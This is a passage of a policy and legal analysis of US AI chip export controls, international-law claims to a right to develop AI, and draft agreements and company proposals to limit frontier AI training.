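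Several provisions loosened the caps. A buyer could order about 1,700 H100s a year without them counting toward its country's cap, and a government that reached a security arrangement with the United States could double its cap. An approved company could build up computing power equal to as many as about 320,000 H100s in one capped country by the end of 2027. Large American cloud companies could also get general approval to build abroad if they kept at least half their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one capped country.

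Fifty thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. A capped country that put its whole allowance in one place could therefore have trained a model large enough to fall under US controls on model weights. It would have struggled to keep up afterwards, because the allowance had to last three years and also cover the chips to run models for customers.

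Most of the protests were about which group a country had been placed in. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the capped group, including Poland, which spends a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member. On the day of the announcement, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, two senior members of the European Commission, replied that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", but they did not claim that Europeans had a right to the chips. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated international trade rules, and Nvidia called it "misguided".

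On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. One reason BIS gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The American government had thus accepted its allies' complaint about discrimination. Nvidia and other American companies wanted to sell them the chips, which helped the allies' case.

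### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

In the same week, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and began to replace the caps with separate deals. The Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. That yearly maximum is at least ten times what the national cap would have allowed over three years, although the diffusion rule counted many American-run data centres separately.

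In return, the Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

The Emirates had made a similar trade in 2009, renouncing enrichment to get American approval for reactors. This time the public terms did not require them to give up any kind of AI development. The conditions concern who else might get the chips and where the Emirates invest. Neither Gulf government needed to claim a right to be supplied, because each had money and energy that American companies wanted.

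### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Until late 2026, American law did little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import, and data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere sold computing time to Chinese AI developers. BIS ended this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

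According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if the owner starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

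Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and about ten and a half years to perform 10^26. So a Chinese company can still rent enough chips abroad to run experiments or serve users, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers them likely routes for smuggling to China. Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed, a local company accused of buying Nvidia chips and sending them on. BIS restored older licence requirements for another set of countries that includes the Gulf states. It also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

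Congress may tighten limits on chip sales to China further. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed stronger limits, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last needed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

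American officials defend these controls as a seller's choice. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that the best chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). That argument explains a refusal to sell to China more fully than it explains why a Malaysian company that has already bought its chips must now ask a foreign government which customers it may serve.

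### What governments object to

Very few official objections use the language of a right to develop AI, though China's come closest. On 17 November its foreign ministry accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries and harming the "legitimate rights and interests" of Chinese companies (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

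The rights in these statements belong to companies, and China describes development as an interest. Its 2023 Initiative went further, claiming "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries. China seems to reserve the language of rights for the United Nations and to use the language of commerce in its disputes with Washington. It has good reason to do so. China restricts exports of rare earths and has drafted controls on its own AI, so if states had a right to buy what they need to develop technology, other governments could invoke that right against China.

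Complaints of discrimination are more common. In June 2026 China's commerce ministry called on the United States to "stop its discriminatory measures", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The November rule also discriminates between companies within one country. Singapore's government noted, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), that companies with American headquarters or parents need no licence if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

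Brazil objects on different grounds, because it is far from the Asian smuggling routes. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no reason for Brazil's listing, and suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok is building a data centre. Queiroz warns in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026) that the rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that Brazil's government responded by assessing the impact.

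China also challenged the first chip rule under trade law, opening a dispute at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for trade judges, and the case has produced no ruling. In November 2026 China's commerce ministry again said that American controls undermine "the international economic and trade order", but it did not name a specific rule that they break.

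Objections based on sovereignty concern the reach of American law. China calls the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction". Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies. But if the conditions stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, he said, "we do not agree with that" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)).

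Anwar spoke mainly about chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule applies to the chips that Malaysian data centres import and to the customers they serve. His government has been much more compliant on data centres. Its trade minister told operators to follow the American rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A week earlier, he had said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor how data centres use advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

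Malaysia and Singapore worry mainly about the commercial effects of the US chip restrictions. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The Straits Times (2026), in *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, reports that by 6 December Prime Minister Anwar had asked two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom.

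Singapore has asked for less than the others. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). By asking for this, Singapore accepts that the supplier decides whom to trust. A government spokesperson also said that Singapore does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent" other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

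Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which in May 2026 asked NPT parties to reject any restrictions on nuclear exchange for peaceful use. The four states have no equivalent of Article IV to cite on chips. They also need American investment. Anwar acknowledged this when he told parliament that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry. The four may have stayed silent about rights as much from weakness as from agreement with the controls.

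### The dispute over distillation

A developer that lacks chips can use distillation to give its model some of the abilities of another developer's stronger model with much less computing power. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, TNW reported. According to Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Two people familiar with Chinese developers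 told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several in narrowing the gap.

China is right that distillation is common, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, so a Chinese company that distills their models to build a competitor has probably broken a contract. The American government treats this breach as a security matter because distillation gives Chinese companies some of the benefit of the chips it bars them from buying.

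The texts China has promoted give little support to a claimed right to knowledge gained through distillation. China's 2024 General Assembly resolution encourages technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" and with respect for intellectual property, and a company that forbids distillation in its terms of service has not agreed to the transfer. China has reportedly defended distillation as a normal practice, which avoids this difficulty because a practice can be normal without anyone having a right to it.

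Distillation also makes it harder to offer a service in place of the technology. A customer can train its own model on the answers it pays for, whereas buying reactor fuel doesn't teach a country how to build centrifuges. An American company that wants to prevent distillation has to check who its customers are and refuse some of them. Stricter checks would reduce foreign developers' access to American models, which might otherwise have made up for the chips they cannot buy.

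### Whether the controls slow development

Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open model was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is larger.

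Chinese developers have had access to many good chips, so a short gap does not show that chips are unimportant. DeepSeek's R1, which made the company famous in January 2025, was built on V3, a model trained on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Other developers rented chips abroad. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Chinese companies have an interest in exaggerating the harm, but this estimate is consistent with the threshold, which is far too low for frontier training. The November rule will be a better test of what controls can do than the four years before it.

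For now, the evidence weakens any claim that the United States is denying China the ability to develop AI. China is free to develop AI and is doing so successfully, but it has no entitlement to the best chips. It has not always acted as if it wanted one. In September 2025 its regulators told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, apparently to help Chinese chip makers.

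If the November rule widens the gap, China's complaint will become more serious but will have no stronger legal basis. A wider gap would also strengthen the American argument that the controls serve a security purpose. If the gap stays at a few months, the United States will find it harder to justify the burden on countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. Those countries have neither China's chip industry nor its AI laboratories, so a refused licence could set them back further than it would China.

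## What law a right to develop AI could rest on

American chip controls can slow another country's AI development, but they do not make it unlawful. No treaty grants a legal right to develop AI, and China's resolution 78/311 refers only to "equal opportunities". A government claiming such a right would have to rely on older and more general law.

| Source | Who holds the right | Freedom to develop | Entitlement to supply | Legal force |
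|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lotus* principle, 1927 | States | Yes, until a rule forbids the activity | None | General international law |
| Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, 1974 | States | Yes, through the right to choose a path of development | States "should" share technology | Recommendation |
| Declaration on the Right to Development, 1986 | Individuals and peoples | Indirectly, through states' right to set development policy | A general duty to cooperate | Recommendation |
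| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, Article 15 | Individuals | Freedom of research | A share in the benefits of science, mainly from one's own government | Binding on its parties |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements | Member governments | None | Limits on export restrictions, with a security exception | Binding on members |

### Freedom by default

The *Lotus* principle, which Joyner applied to enrichment, comes from a case about a collision on the high seas in August 1926 between a French steamer and a Turkish ship that killed eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey had to cite a rule allowing the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice split evenly, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.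 The court held that each state may follow whatever principles it considers "best and most suitable" where no rule prohibits an action.

No general rule forbids a state to train a large AI model, so on this principle every state may do so. A later and more relevant ruling came in 1986, when the International Court of Justice found, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that no rules limit a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. If a government may build any weapon it has not renounced, it can hardly need permission to build a civilian model.

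Some lawyers reject the inference that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. When the court used similar reasoning about Kosovo's declaration of independence in 2010, Judge Bruno Simma called it an "old, tired view of international law". He thought the law might sometimes tolerate an act without granting a right to it. The difference matters little to a government that only wants to be left alone.

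The *Lotus* principle gives a state what Hohfeld called a liberty. This matters when other states get in the way, because exporters have the same liberty to refuse to sell. The case also helps the United States answer China's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction". The judges held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory, but may often apply its laws to conduct abroad. American officials put pressure on Malaysian data centres by threatening to withhold future chips, which doesn't require them to act on Malaysian territory. But lawyers today usually expect a real connection between a state and the foreign conduct it regulates, and American technology inside a chip is a fairly weak one.

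A state also gives up this freedom wherever it accepts a limit. The judges observed that governments negotiate conventions to reduce the discretion that general law leaves them.

### The 1974 Charter

In the 1970s developing countries tried to rewrite the rules of the world economy through the UN General Assembly. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican diplomat who had sought a "duty to contribute" in the NPT, chaired the group that drafted their main text, the *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*.

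Article 13 of the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States gives every state a right to benefit from progress in science and technology. This is the nearest thing in general law to a state's right to AI, but it does not include a right to build AI, since a country that rents access to a foreign model is already benefiting. Under the same article, states "should" promote the transfer of technology, with proper regard for the rights of its owners. The drafters probably chose the weaker word "should" deliberately, because they used "duty" in the next article, on expanding world trade.

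Article 7 is more useful to a government that wants to build its own models. It gives each state the right to choose its "means and goals of development" and all states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles. A government could argue that an embargo on chips is such an obstacle. But the Charter is a General Assembly resolution, so neither article binds states unless it reflects customary law.

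### Rights that belong to people

Article 1 of the Declaration on the Right to Development describes development as an "inalienable" human right that belongs to "every human person and all peoples". The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with the United States voting against and eight states abstaining. The declaration mainly gives states duties, although Article 2 also gives them a right to make national development policies.

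A government can claim a right to development on its people's behalf, but the right can also be used against that government. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains a binding right to development, and in 2010 the African Union's leaders endorsed a finding that Kenya had violated that right when it evicted the Endorois, a herding community, from their land around Lake Bogoria. People displaced by a data centre might have a stronger claim under this right than the government that wanted it built.

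The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, has greater legal force. Article 15 recognizes everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" and requires governments to respect the freedom needed for research. China is a party. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has not ratified it.

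A scientist could invoke Article 15 against her own government if it banned her research without good reason. A compute threshold would interfere with the freedom to do research, but Article 4 allows limits that are set by law and promote the general welfare. In 2020, the committee that monitors the Covenant also advised governments to act against threats to life, or serious and irreversible harm, even where the science is uncertain. The right to science therefore leaves a good deal of room for limits on frontier AI.

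The Covenant also commits its parties to "international assistance and co-operation". In 2005, during talks on a complaints procedure, Britain, Canada and France said this was a moral obligation rather than a legal one. A poorer country would have trouble using this commitment to claim a right to chips.

### Trade law and its security exception

Trade law is the only candidate that directly restricts what exporting governments may do. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibits WTO members from banning exports or setting quotas on them, with some exceptions. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against China's export quotas on rare earths. The American rule that caps the computing power sold to China at half of what American customers receive also looks like a quota. Agreements that give buyers in some member countries easier access than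 buyers in others must also satisfy Article I's rule against discrimination.

The United States relies on Article XXI of the GATT, under which a member may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The article lists the circumstances, including trade that supplies a military establishment and a "war or other emergency in international relations". American officials maintain that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that panels may check whether an emergency exists, found that one did, and accepted Russia's defence.

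In December 2022 other panels rejected the American argument that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lost its quorum in 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. The rulings therefore never took effect, and China could expect the same outcome if it won a case over chips.

On the merits, the United States has a better case on chips than it had on steel, because armed forces use advanced chips directly and relations with China are tense. The same defence would be harder to sustain for a cap on chip exports to Switzerland, such as the one in the diffusion rule that BIS has since repealed.

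Even a complete victory would only remove a government's restriction, and Nvidia could still choose not to sell. One provision of the WTO's intellectual property agreement goes a little further by requiring developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed members. The Democratic Republic of Congo could cite it, but Brazil, China and Malaysia could not. A developed country might be able to satisfy it with a tax break.

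### Duties to prevent harm across borders

The same general law that leaves states free to develop AI requires them to take care that activities on their territory do not injure others. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* traces this duty to a few old disputes. In one, fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in the American state of Washington. The arbitrators ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes such damage.

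Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply two versions of the duty to AI. The first comes from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, in which Albania had failed to warn British warships about mines in its waters. Under this version, a state must not let others use its territory for acts that it knows, or should know, violate another state's rights. The second is the no-harm principle, which requires a state to take care when an activity risks significant harm across a border, even if the activity is lawful.

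Suppose a company releases a model with a foreseeable fault that disables hospitals in a neighbouring country. Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, so the company's home state might be responsible if it had made no reasonable effort to prevent this, but not merely because the harm occurred. Coco and Dias suggest meeting this duty through impact assessments, testing, human oversight and regulation.

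None of these measures is a ban. The UN's International Law Commission went into more detail about hazardous activities in articles it completed in 2001. Under the articles, a government should authorise the activity in advance, assess the risk, and notify and consult the states it could affect. If they cannot agree, the government must take those states' interests into account but may still go ahead.

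Governments also disagree about whether the duty applies to AI at all. The Commission limited its articles to physical harm, although Coco and Dias cite cases in which states applied the principle more widely. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated preventing environmental harm as a duty of every state. The judges did not say expressly whether a broader duty covers other kinds of harm, a point made on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast from Cambridge.

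The closest existing argument is about cyberattacks. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, the African Union affirms that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. African governments, which would be among the most likely to claim a right to AI, have thus accepted a duty that could limit it. Britain, which has leading AI companies, has been more doubtful, saying in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace.

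### Whether the harm is too uncertain

Some lawyers believe that states already have a legal duty to regulate advanced AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) base this duty on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law, and that together with the human right to life it obliges governments to act against the risk of human extinction. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly argues that people have a right to their governments' protection from catastrophic harm by AI.

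Opponents reply that the danger is speculative. When California considered a law on frontier models in 2024, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said it would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". The objection also has legal versions. The arbitrators in the Canadian smelter case required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. Some scholars confine it to the environment. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* adds that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, so they may not be responsible for some of what an autonomous AI system does.

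Recent rulings have weakened the demand for proof of harm. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state fails in its due diligence if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". According to Völkerrechtsblog, the International Court of Justice adopted this in its climate opinion and added that the required care rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, counts a "low probability of disastrous impacts" as a risk that states must address. All three were dealing with the environment. Vanuatu's ambassador gave the reason for precaution during the climate talks of 1991, when small islands were told to wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." That reason applies equally to a technology that might cause irreversible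 harm.

Uncertainty helps a state more in resisting claims for compensation than in justifying a failure to take precautions. After an accident, the injured state has to link the harm to a particular government's failure. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that the law on responsibility for cross-border AI harm remains underdeveloped. Coco and Dias also think that a state breaches the two duties only once harm occurs, which would leave a neighbouring state with little to litigate beforehand. The climate opinion suggests that a breach can occur earlier, when a government disregards a plausible risk.

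Druzin and colleagues make a reasonable case that governments should not ignore the risk from advanced AI, but no court has gone as far as they do in claiming that the law already requires regulation. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate would not specify where a government must set a compute threshold or when it must stop a training run. It would mainly defeat the claim that a state may develop AI without regard for others. Article 30 of the 1974 Charter sets a similar limit by making states responsible for preventing environmental damage beyond their borders.

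### Whether repeated resolutions could create a right

A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. General Assembly resolutions can only be evidence of that belief.

The 1974 Charter shows how this can fail. The UN General Assembly (1974) adopted it by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The UN General Assembly (1975) then passed a follow-up resolution by 114 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. West Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, and Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands were among those that abstained. The states with most of the technology and capital therefore withheld their support both times.

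In a 1977 case about Libya's nationalisation of two American oil companies, the arbitrator René-Jean Dupuy held that the Charter's rules on seizing foreign property were not customary law, because the main industrial states had not accepted them. He instead applied an older Assembly resolution that both rich and poor countries had supported. His ruling did not concern Article 13, but a claimed right to AI would probably fail the same test, since the only Assembly text on AI or peaceful uses that asserts a right of states is the one that 53 states opposed in 2024.

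State practice also counts against an entitlement to be supplied, since neither the United States nor China behaves as if the law required it to share. The United States refuses to export its best chips to China, and China has drafted licensing rules for its own AI.

A customary freedom to develop AI would be easier to prove, since states build models openly and nobody calls this illegal. But it would add little to the *Lotus* principle unless it also obliged other states not to interfere. States can also agree by treaty to depart from a customary rule unless it is a peremptory norm, and no government has shown that a peremptory norm protects AI development.

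### When the claim becomes useful

As long as nothing prohibits frontier AI, a state needs no special right to develop it. A government that claims such a right gains little in court, but it may be preparing for a negotiation like the one that produced Article IV.

If governments negotiate a limit on AI, those that expect to lose from it can cite Article 13 of the 1974 Charter or the right to development to argue for a savings clause, a narrower limit or a promise of assistance. Even a weak legal claim can help them, because the other governments want their signatures. Once a state has signed, its freedom to develop AI depends on the agreement's terms, and a right the agreement omits will be hard to establish under general international law.

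A state that refuses to sign a treaty restricting AI keeps its freedom to develop it, because a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. But the state may lose the means to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers, would deny AI chips to countries that do not join. Such a country could complain under trade law, and the signatories would invoke that law's security exception.

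## Draft agreements to limit frontier AI and what they leave states free to do

Researchers and AI companies have begun to propose limits for a future treaty. The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think it could cause human extinction and want governments to stop companies from building it until someone knows how to do so safely, which might take decades.

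### The MIRI draft

Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without approval.

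These limits would bind the United States and China as well as everyone else. The ban allows training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs now exceed 10^25 FLOP, so every leading laboratory would have to stop runs of that size. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. By MIRI's count, 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025.

To make the limits enforceable, parties would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might use 40% of that speed, so together they do:

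16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. MIRI estimates seven days and two years because it assumes 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. On either estimate, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could reach the range that requires approval but would struggle to reach the banned level.

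An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. Either country could veto the technical staff's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could tighten the thresholds immediately for thirty days. Other parties could send recommendations, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. The Non-Aligned Movement complains that a few dozen nuclear suppliers wrote their rules without consulting importers, and under this agreement only two governments would write the rules.

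States that stayed out would normally get no AI chips. Given credible evidence that such a state was working towards superintelligence, parties could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. A party could withdraw on a year's notice but would first have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The NPT requires three months' notice and lets the departing state keep its reactors and centrifuges.

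### Permissions in place of a right

MIRI modelled the preamble of its draft agreement on the NPT's and included the aim to "preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". The commentary also cites Articles I, III and VIII of the NPT as precedents, but not Article IV, and the draft contains no equivalent of that article.

The draft agreement leaves room for civilian work. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosis and drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general abilities. The technical staff "may authorize" exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities they consider safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Parties could normally buy chips from one another.

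The freedom to train below 10^22 FLOP is the strongest of these provisions because it needs no one's consent, but the Council can lower that threshold. The medical exception is discretionary, and either the United States or China could veto it. The Council that refused an exception would also hear any complaint that the refusal was unfair.

The draft also offers little in exchange for restraint. Parties would get no access to models they had not trained unless the owner agreed. MIRI says an incentive to join is that parties could own and make chips without other states taking action against them. Most governments can already do this, subject to American export rules, so joining would largely let them keep an ability they have now.

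The same limits would also affect states differently, because companies could keep running models they had already trained, including those far above the threshold for the new ban. The draft would in effect divide states by whether they had built a frontier model before a cut-off date, as the NPT does for nuclear weapons. Most states without one would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

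### Access to chips and the right to leave

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much looser arrangement called the Secure Chips Agreement. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Those states could still train frontier models, provided the training was not too risky. Like the IAEA, the agency would carry out inspections and also promote research, access and benefit-sharing.

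Belfield calls this an NPT for AI, but it most resembles Article III of the NPT, which forbids nuclear exports without safeguards. A compliant state could buy chips, though no member would be obliged to sell them. The agreement would still improve on current American policy in one respect, because a state under export controls would know what it had to do to have them lifted.

Belfield acknowledges that critics may say the agreement repeats the NPT's unfair division between states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. The reply is that American chip controls already reach the whole world and are likely to continue. That may persuade a chip-importing state to accept the agreement as the better option, but it does not make the division fair.

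How a limit ends also affects how much freedom a state gives up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement to limit compute, and recommends that it expire after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

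Under the MIRI draft, the limits would stay until both the United States and China agreed to lift them. Iran objected to the same feature in the Security Council's order to suspend enrichment. Under Finke's plan, the limits would expire after five years unless the parties agreed to continue them. Governments would find that easier to sign, but it would be weaker because, as Finke recognises, developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the five years preparing for a much larger training run.

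Finke treats a right to withdraw as a concession that keeps states in the agreement. A government's view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and a government is more likely to cheat if it sees no lawful way to leave.

### The companies' proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

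Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

A law of this kind would bind companies and leave other states as free as they are now. But Amodei does not accept that every state should be free to reach the frontier first. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes this passage and disagrees. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown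 would probably need an international deal.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Their essay acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, but proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), commenting on the essay, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that rises only after a safety test would still bind anyone who failed it. The larger gap is that the essay names nobody outside the companies to judge the test results.

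The proposed measure is perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki had put it forward a week earlier. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of two is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and before later training.

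The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's score, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when it had fallen to about 0.76.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected in a reply on 4 December that the scores are not comparable, because each company calculates its score on its own private code, and that pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same score, near 0.904, but they rated 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from later training, including reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. If governments capped only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more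 dangerous path".

Kaplan's objections are more serious for a treaty than for an agreement among companies. Malaysia, Brazil and China could not check a score computed on OpenAI's private code. An international agency could run its own secret test on every model, which would provide a common scale but would not answer Kaplan's second objection.

| Proposal | Who would accept the limit | Main limit | What stays free | When the limit lifts |
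|---|---|---|---|---|
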